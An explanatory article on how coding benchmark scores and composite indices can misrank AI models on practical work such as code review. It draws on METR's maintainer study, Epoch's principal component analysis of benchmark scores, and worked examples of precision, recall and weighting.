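# Why benchmark scores can miss how well AI models do practical work such as code review

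## What do benchmark scores measure, and what does a code reviewer do?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. AI companies publish benchmark scores with each new release, and buyers use them to compare models. For programming, most of the tasks ask a model to write or repair code, and software does most of the grading. People who work with the models every day often disagree with the resulting rankings. They may find one model better at reviewing a colleague's code or planning a change, although its score is no higher. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what the scores measure and what the work involves. Code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change before a project accepts it, is a good case to examine because researchers have studied it for decades and it now has its own benchmarks.

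### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench Verified, whose scores were for a time standard in announcements of new models, draws its tasks from real pull requests. A pull request, or PR, is a change to a codebase that a developer submits for review and that someone merges into the main code if the project accepts it. To build the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Each of these had resolved a reported issue and included tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it.

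Many of those tasks turned out to be unfair or vague. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, after which OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released a cleaner set of 500. (OpenAI sells models that the benchmark ranks.)

One of the good tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that its kernS function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives the text of that report and the whole SymPy codebase from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and should now pass. For this task, such a test checks that kernS returns the right expression. Tests in the second group passed before and must still pass, which catches a patch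 that fixes kernS but breaks something else. The task counts as resolved if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

No person reads the patch, so a clumsy fix scores the same as an elegant one, even if a maintainer (someone with the authority to accept or refuse changes) would reject it. Models with similar totals can also solve different issues. When Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama did.

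The tasks are also narrow. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour, by the annotators' estimates, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. They also stress that scores depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. GPT-4o resolved 23% of the tasks in a harness called SWE-Agent and 33.2% in another called Agentless. The percentage therefore measures a model and a harness together, although people usually attribute it to the model alone.

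In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests or descriptions. In one, the tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, and the share across all 500 is lower. Even so, the tasks known to be flawed number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated the year before.

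Models can also pass tests by relying on memory. On a Django task whose tests require a parameter that the issue never clearly asks for, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes and passed. The count of passed tests was accurate, but it partly measured what models remembered. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

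### What an overall index adds

An overall score combines results from many tasks or benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, publishes one for coding agents, which are models working inside a harness. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the index is the plain average of the agent's scores on three benchmarks, which have 322 tasks in total, and each agent attempts every task three times.

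The largest component, FrontierCode, has 132 changes to open-source projects, graded on whether a maintainer would merge them. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. A patch that fails any essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%. Some of those checks require reading the code as well as running it, so Artificial Analysis uses a model judge, an AI model that grades other models' output. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, reads the patch and decides whether it meets each item on a list. Terminal-Bench has 66 command-line tasks, in areas from machine learning to security. SWE-Atlas-QnA has 124 questions about how a codebase works, and an answer counts only if it satisfies every item on its list.

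Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* compares agents in the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. These are scores for three leading models at high-effort settings:

| Model and harness | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Atlas-QnA | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 49 | 64 | 62 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 44 | 65 | 66 | 58 |
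| GPT-6.2 Astra, Codex | 42 | 64 | 55 | 53 |

An index covers more kinds of work than a single benchmark, so an agent can't reach the top on bug fixes alone, and a flaw in one benchmark moves the total only a third as much as it moves that benchmark's own score. But the average hides differences between models. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 58, though Fable is five points better at producing changes fit to merge and Opus is four points better at answering questions about code. Scores also depend on the harness. GLM-5.3-Flash scores 39 in one of the two harnesses and 28 in the other. The mix of benchmarks keeps changing too. The firm has issued eight versions of the index since May 2026, so a 58 today isn't comparable to a 58 from June.

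None of the three components involves reviewing code. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that a higher score "does not mean the agent is best for every workflow." A workflow is a recurring piece of real work with its own steps and standards.

### One pull request under review

Reviewers have far more to read now that AI agents write so much of the code. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Review capacity was named as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software by 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI review tool and benefits from a shortage of reviewers. However,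 Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, also cites figures that suggest a growing review load at Meta, where changes per developer per month rose 51% over a year and the average change roughly doubled in length.

In an invented example of code review, a developer at an online shop opens a pull request that adds discount codes to the checkout. The diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes, has 150 lines across four files.

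A reviewer starts with the description of the change and the issue behind it. *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 real reviews by ten experienced reviewers. In 23 of them, the reviewer built up this kind of context before inspecting the code. Reviewers then know what to expect from the change, and often have an ideal version in mind to compare it with. For small changes, reviewers in the study usually read the diff from top to bottom. For larger ones, they reviewed the easy files first, started at the core of the change, or split it into chunks.

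Our reviewer opens the shop's tax function, which the pull request doesn't touch, and realises that the new code subtracts the discount after the shop has added tax. Customers would pay tax on money they never spent. She could find this defect only by reading code outside the change. She also notices that reloading the page applies the discount twice, which is a second defect. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied reviewers at Microsoft more than a decade ago and concluded that understanding the change was the reviewers' main difficulty. Developers told them that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review.

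The reviewer next considers the design. The new code calculates prices inside the checkout page, although the project has a separate pricing module. Every test might pass, but the next person to change a price would still have to look in two places. Google says it divides these judgements into three approvals. A fellow engineer checks that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase checks that it belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language checks that it follows the agreed style. One person often gives all three. Google considers whether a change will stay understandable as the codebase grows more important than catching errors, and Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* likewise places design review before code quality review.

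By now the reviewer has six observations: the two defects, the misplaced price calculation, a missing test for expired codes, a vague variable name, and a loop that she would have written differently. She has to choose which to raise, because the code's author must deal with each comment. Google tells reviewers not to propose alternatives out of personal preference, so she leaves out the loop. She marks the comment about the variable name as optional. Reviewers don't always choose well. Of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified, 29% concerned improvements such as readability or unused code, and 14% concerned defects, most of them small slips in logic. One senior developer told them about reviews in which someone had commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

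The reviewer also has to word her comments carefully. "Reloading the page applies the discount twice" is more useful than "state handling looks fragile" because the author can see what to fix. In her comment on the pricing module, the reviewer follows Google's advice and asks why the calculation sits in the checkout page before calling it a mistake, since the author may have had a reason.

Finally, she gives a verdict and requests changes. The author revises, she looks again, and the cycle repeats until she approves the pull request or the author abandons it. In the study by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, 11 of the 25 reviews ended in a request for changes, 9 in comments without a verdict, and 5 in approval. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier step, deciding which changes deserve a reviewer's attention at all. Houck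 adds that teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code and train junior engineers, which a list of defects would not record.

### Putting a number on a review

Suppose an evaluator turns this pull request into a benchmark task. This requires an answer key, a list of the issues that the benchmark treats as the correct findings. Suppose the key has four entries: the two defects, the misplaced calculation and the missing test.

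Model A posts five comments, and three of them match the key. Its precision, the share of its comments that identify real issues, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the known issues that it found, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Evaluators often merge the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Model A's F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or 67%. Model B posts only two comments, and both are right. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is also 67%.

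Most teams would prefer one of these reviewers to the other. Model A catches more problems but wastes some of the author's time, while Model B's comments are always worth reading but miss half the problems. A team that handles payments may want Model A, but a team with hundreds of pull requests waiting might well soon stop using it.

### The case against choosing by score

Benchmark scores can miss practical usefulness even when the benchmarks are well made. Even if every test is fair, no model has seen the answers, and two models resolve the same share of tasks, the scores measure only whether the finished work passed. They don't directly measure which faults a model notices in someone else's code, how it plans a long job before it starts editing, or whether a busy person can act on what it writes. For someone who mostly needs those abilities, differences in them may matter more than a few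 points on an index. There may even be a rank reversal, where the model that leads on one measure trails on another. The closer the leading scores are, the more the choice of model depends on what the scores leave out.

One objection is that writing code and reviewing it both depend on understanding code, so a model that improves at one will probably improve at the other, and the score may be a decent guide to both. Whether this is right depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated, and on whether the differences that users report would also appear in a blind comparison.

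Nathan Lambert's *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, gives a user's view of two models after a few days with both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had come out on the same day that February. Lambert barely looked at the benchmark results because they could not have convinced him that either model was much better. Codex seemed to him slightly better at finding and fixing bugs. But it needed more detailed instructions for mundane jobs, such as tidying a branch of code and submitting the pull request, where it could skip files or put things in odd places. He trusted Claude to understand the context and generally get it right. He would recommend Claude to a reader with little experience of software, and his general advice was to keep using several models.

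Lambert hedged his claim about bugs. He called the edge minor, based much of the claim on what others had written, and mentioned trusted friends who strongly favored Codex for an advantage he hadn't managed to "unlock." He had also used Claude Code extensively before the comparison, so some of the ease he felt may have come from practice. He gave no count of bugs found or instructions repeated, and both companies have since replaced the models he compared.

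## How can a single overall score hide differences between models?

A model's overall score predicts its scores on particular tests surprisingly well. Models that do well on mathematics problems, for example, tend to do well on programming tasks too. But buyers usually choose between a few leading models of about the same age, and the overall score is much less useful for predicting how those models differ on particular tests, so impressions like Lambert's of Claude and Codex still matter.

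### The case for one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes an overall score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks. (Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells models that the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method and worked on it with Epoch. Epoch owns the index.)

A plain average wouldn't work because most models have results on only some of the 41 benchmarks. A model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than one tested only on hard ones. Epoch therefore works out how hard each benchmark is from the models that were tested on more than one. If a dozen models score about 80% on one benchmark and about 30% on another, the second is harder. A new model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark has then done better than a new model that scores 50% on the easier one, even though the two have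 no benchmark in common. Linking benchmarks in this way also puts models from different years on the same scale, even though the benchmarks that separated the old models are too easy to separate the new ones.

All this assumes that each model has a single level of capability that shows up on every benchmark. That assumption holds fairly well. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median across all pairs was 0.73. (Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

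With a correlation of 0.68, two benchmarks will rank a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about three times out of four, compared with half the time by chance. So a team that has no review benchmark and is choosing among models of very different strength could sensibly start with the overall score.

Epoch also compared each benchmark with the index and found a median correlation of 0.90. That figure is inflated because the index includes every one of those benchmarks. Even so, the lowest correlation was only 0.46, so the index was a poor guide to performance on at least one of them.

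### What is left after general capability

Correlations of this kind compare two benchmarks at a time, while principal component analysis compares all of them together. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, choosing the weights so that this sum, called the first component, captures as much of the variation in the table as possible. The first component would account for nearly all the variation if the benchmarks all measured the same thing, and very little if they measured unrelated things. The second component is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and later components are built the same way.

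Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after Google released Gemini 3, applies this method to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model that does well on this component is good at most things. These weights range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, with SWE-bench Verified at 0.23.

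Some of the other half is noise. Epoch compared the components with those that random data of the same shape would produce, and found only one more that stood out, which it calls borderline significant. This component gives positive weight to benchmarks that require long tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), which test office work and computer use. It gives negative weight to a test of video understanding (−0.35) and to the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The post's author interpreted it as a mixture of being good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics, while a colleague who saw the same list said it described Claude.

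The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the list is not a good basis for choosing a model today. But it shows that one company's models can share a recognisable profile that a general score leaves out.

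The evidence is of borderline significance, and it also relies partly on estimated data. Epoch filled each of the table's many gaps with an estimate from the five most similar cases. These estimates probably make the table more regular than complete data would be, so "about half" is best read as a rough figure.

### One ability, or many that rise together?

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that must each be improved separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

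AI has fit both the contingent picture and the deep one at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent picture. Early large language models fit the deep picture, since they learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Benchmark scores look much the same under either picture. The post's author counts the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent picture, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, although that training could also generalise well to other tasks.

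If a general ability drives performance across tasks, a model with a higher overall score should write better code reviews, even if the index doesn't include any. But if models get better at code review only when developers work on it, a team can't tell from a score on other tasks whether a developer has done that work.

Model size may also explain the dominant component. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, points out that larger models do better on nearly everything, so researchers who look for one common factor will tend to find size and label it ability. Psychologists invented these methods for human test-takers, where this problem didn't arise. Kearns instead fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities produce the scores, with some measurement error. On results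 from a public leaderboard of open models, several interpretable abilities replaced the dominant factor. Kearns's model fitted the data better than a standard factor model. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a rival method that estimates abilities without allowing for measurement error.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used the same leaderboard, with more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks, to compare six possible structures for the abilities behind the scores. One had a single general ability, and another had a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark. The structure that did best overall combined a general ability with something specific to each benchmark. The researchers tested each structure on answers they had held back. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the single-ability structure gave the right one a higher probability of being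 correct about 90% of the time, compared with about 95% for the combined structure. The structure with only separate abilities predicted the answers about as well as the combined one, but it couldn't explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together.

Hardy and colleagues also found that information about who contributed a model was associated with about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than its architecture was. This makes it harder to read a leaderboard as a list of abilities. However, many of the entries are variants of a few open base models, and none of these percentages should be applied to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The general pattern of a large shared ability with real differences left over does seem likely to apply to them.

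### Equal averages, opposite strengths

The simplest way to lose those differences is to average them. Here are two invented models with scores out of 100 for three kinds of work:

| | Writing code | Reviewing code | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Model D | 50 | 75 | 70 | 65 |

Models C and D tie on a leaderboard. A team that mostly needs reviews might give reviewing 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each, which gives Model C 59 and Model D 69. If another team gives writing the 60%, C gets 71 and D gets 59. Both teams use the same six scores, but each has a clear favourite that the average doesn't show.

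A plain average is also a choice of weights. It says that writing, reviewing and planning matter equally, which is true of very few jobs. (A more elaborate method such as Epoch's avoids some problems with averages, but it still reduces each model to one number, and two models can reach the same number by different routes. Epoch publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, which recover part of the profile.)

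Even when tests are weighted equally, they don't influence the ranking equally. The three leading models in the Coding Agent Index are within a point of each other on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Nearly all of the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the other two benchmarks, so a team that cares mainly about command-line work would learn very little from that gap.

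### Skills that get no weight

An average includes only the skills that its tests cover, so any other skill has a weight of zero, however much a user may care about it.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a broader score than its Coding Agent Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter:

| Area | Tests and their weights |
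|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

None of the nine tests in the index is a code review test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 13 further entries for tests outside the index, two of them under coding, and none is named as a review test. A model could go from finding a tenth of the defects in a pull request to finding all of them, and its index score wouldn't change unless the same training also made it better at one of the nine tests.

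Code review scores would probably have tracked the index's other scores to some extent, since writing and reviewing both depend on understanding code. How closely depends on which of Epoch's two worlds is closer to ours, and we can't tell from the index because it includes no review scores to compare with the rest.

Tests with a small weight have little effect on the index. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode raises it by 1.5 points, and the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by half a point. New versions can also drop tests. Version 5 dropped three, including GDPval-AA, in which a judge compares finished pieces of professional work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on the older version 4.3.2, which still counted GDPval-AA. Opus 5.5 also scored 58 on version 5, but the match is a coincidence because the tests and weights had changed.

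The score also leaves out time and money, although Artificial Analysis reports both next to it. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 takes 44.1 minutes for an average task in the index, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models, and costs $26.54 per task. A team might accept that for a difficult migration, but it could rule the model out for code review, where it would have to comment quickly on every small pull request.

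### Why close rivals are harder to rank

Epoch's correlations come from models of very different ages and abilities, so they look stronger than they would among the models on a buyer's shortlist, a limitation Epoch acknowledges. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, and easy comparisons like that raise the correlation. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch warns that benchmarks may rank some models differently when the range is that narrow.

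Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a standard formula gives its approximate size. Let r be the correlation between two tests across all models. Let u be the spread of the shortlisted models' scores on the first test, divided by the spread for all models. If the shortlist is only 30% as spread out as the whole field, u is 0.3. The correlation within the shortlist is then

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

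The formula follows from putting both tests on a scale where the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) across all models is 1. A model's score on the second test is then r times its score on the first, plus some scatter with variance 1 − r². Within the shortlist, scores on the first test vary less, so the variance of the predictable part of the second score (r times the first score) falls from r² to r²u². The variance of the scatter stays the same. The second score therefore has a total variance of 1 − r² + r²u², and its standard deviation is the square root of that. Dividing the standard deviation of the predictable part, ru, by the standard deviation of the second score gives r′.

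With Epoch's 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories and a u of 0.3, r′ comes to about 0.27. Other values of u give:

| Spread of shortlist compared with all models (u) | Correlation, starting from 0.68 | How often two tests agree on which of two models is better | Correlation, starting from 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 74% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 59% | 0.36 |
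| 0.1 | 0.09 | 53% | 0.13 |

The agreement column also starts from 0.68. By the third row, knowing which of two models leads on one test helps predict which leads on the other only slightly better than a coin toss.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured the 0.3. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the scatter is the same for weak and strong models, and that buyers choose the shortlist using only the first test. It applies to ordinary correlations, whereas Epoch's are rank correlations, and the agreement percentages also assume that scores follow a bell curve. Real data would give different values, but the correlation would very likely still be weaker among the shortlisted models than among all models if the scatter among the best models is similar to the scatter among the rest.

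The models on a real shortlist have similar overall scores. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra had 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol had 55. Even small differences between overall score and skill at code review could put those three in a different order on a code review test.

Scatter in scores reflects luck as well as real differences in what models are good at, so a weak correlation among rival models doesn't prove that each has its own strengths. The same differences would have to reappear when someone repeats the test.

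### A reversal between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5

In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Intelligence Index from the company's own Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable as a model for the hardest technical work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it a score of 65, seven points higher than Opus 5.5 scored two weeks earlier on a nearly identical version of the index. The two models tie on the Coding Agent Index, but a buyer who could afford Fable and looked only at the overall score would use it for everything.

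In his newsletter review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that, among the benchmark results Anthropic chose to publish, Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. On both, a judge evaluates the finished work, so the grading isn't fully objective. The index's weights make this reversal in rank hard to see in the overall score. GDPval-AA was removed from the index 13 days before Fable came out, so a lead there no longer affects the score. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so trailing by five points on it would lower Fable's overall score by 0.75 of a point, and a five-point lead on FrontierCode would cancel that loss exactly.

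Opus may be better at some specific kind of work, but its narrow lead on a judged test doesn't show that it produces better finished work in general. The lead could come from chance, or from a judge who prefers one model's style. Mowshowitz also singles out Fable's large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects, and thinks this gain alone shows that Fable can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

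Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the default for most tasks and Fable for the hardest projects in coding, finance and the sciences. That advice may reflect price as much as quality, since Fable costs twice as much per token. But price doesn't explain why Mowshowitz chooses Opus for editing. Unless he is in a hurry, he runs it at its highest effort setting because he finds it "actively better" at editing than Fable, which scores seven points higher.

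## What do standard coding tests leave out of a developer's work?

Most coding benchmarks stop when a patch passes its tests. In a real project, a maintainer then has to be willing to merge it, and leaving out that judgment makes models look considerably more useful than they are. Developers also ask AI agents for plans, explanations and reviews, which don't produce a patch. It is harder to show that leaving out these requests changes which model ranks highest.

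### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Those three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

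The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 to check whether good patches were failing the tests. It found valid patches among them for only one of the 27 issues they covered, so in its main analysis it assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed.

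Maintainers also reject some good code. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

That baseline is rough because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere from 62% down to 43%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

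After the adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues but got a maintainer's approval on only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the human work they turn down.

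A more lenient standard made little difference. When METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, scores were still about half as high as on the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. But pytest had only one reviewer, who may have been strict.

### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Objections to style explain only part of the gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the refused patches had functional errors, which the tests had missed.

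Code can pass its tests without meeting its specification. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of longer software projects, describes an agent that removed part of a compiler's interface even though the specification required it. The tests still passed because a fallback in another function happened to catch the resulting error. Anyone who later tried to build on the missing interface would have found the problem quickly.

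The reasons patches failed also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its unsuccessful patches failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, but the difference barely showed in the test results. The maintainers had similar numbers of test-passing patches to review from each model: 61 from GPT-5, 60 from Opus 4 and 63 from Sonnet 4.5.

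METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
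| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when judged by the maintainers. This reversal is shaky because SWE-bench Verified covers too narrow a range of task lengths to estimate time horizons well, and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. A difference between two minutes and four therefore means little. The overall drop from the first column to the second is much more reliable.

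The study offers only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The trend is also based on five models. When METR included only the models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. At scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

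### One attempt, without advice

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas most human contributors revise their work after a review. The human patches in the baseline were the finished versions, so these numbers do not give a fair comparison between models and people. METR also made no special effort to make the models follow each project's standards, and it suspects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems.

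The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

Telling a model the rules would probably close only part of the gap. The blogger rawveg, in *95% Solved*, describes research by Ming Zhong and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4, one of the models METR tested, followed five coding instructions at once only 46.75% of the time. Newer models may well be better at this, but a model can still break rules it has been given, and a maintainer will still have to notice when it does.

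Acceptance rates in live projects can be much higher. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had merged 73.5% of the agent-written pull requests it examined. These pull requests were refactorings, which tidy code without changing what it does, and people in a live project can choose which changes to submit and then revise them. Many of the merged changes also introduced warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for likely mistakes and poor style.

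Whether a fix gets merged is also an imperfect measure of its quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen made it faster, and nine made no significant difference or slowed it down. In 17 of the 28 fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown a maintainer that the fix worked.

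Maintainers also care about things that no patch contains. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. These are stated preferences, and the same people may act differently when they have many pull requests to review. Still, a benchmark that grades only a patch can't measure whether a pull request meets most of these criteria.

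### Newer models, stricter tests

No one appears to have repeated METR's study with models released in 2026. The newest model it tested, Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap it found may not apply to the scores of newer models such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their own standards into checks, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some checks are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a patch may change, or run the agent's own tests on the old code to confirm that they fail. A model judges readability and design. The prompts include the project's guidelines on testing and style, whereas METR's models got no special help with these.

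One task is to write a function called LOG_WARNING that prints warnings, and to use it for every warning in the project. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The result looks the same on screen. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place, so the maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch.

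In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks than the previous version and requires patches to meet more criteria. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Google's Gemini 4 Argon grew from 7 points on the previous version (54.6% against 47.5%) to 19 on the new one (45.5% against 26.3%). GPT-6 Astra stayed close behind Opus on both. The stricter criteria may have exposed a difference between Opus and Gemini that the easier version hid, but the larger tasks could also explain the wider gap.

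These scores depend partly on quality, so they aren't merge rates and can't be compared with METR's to see whether models have improved. Cognition's standard may also be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged.

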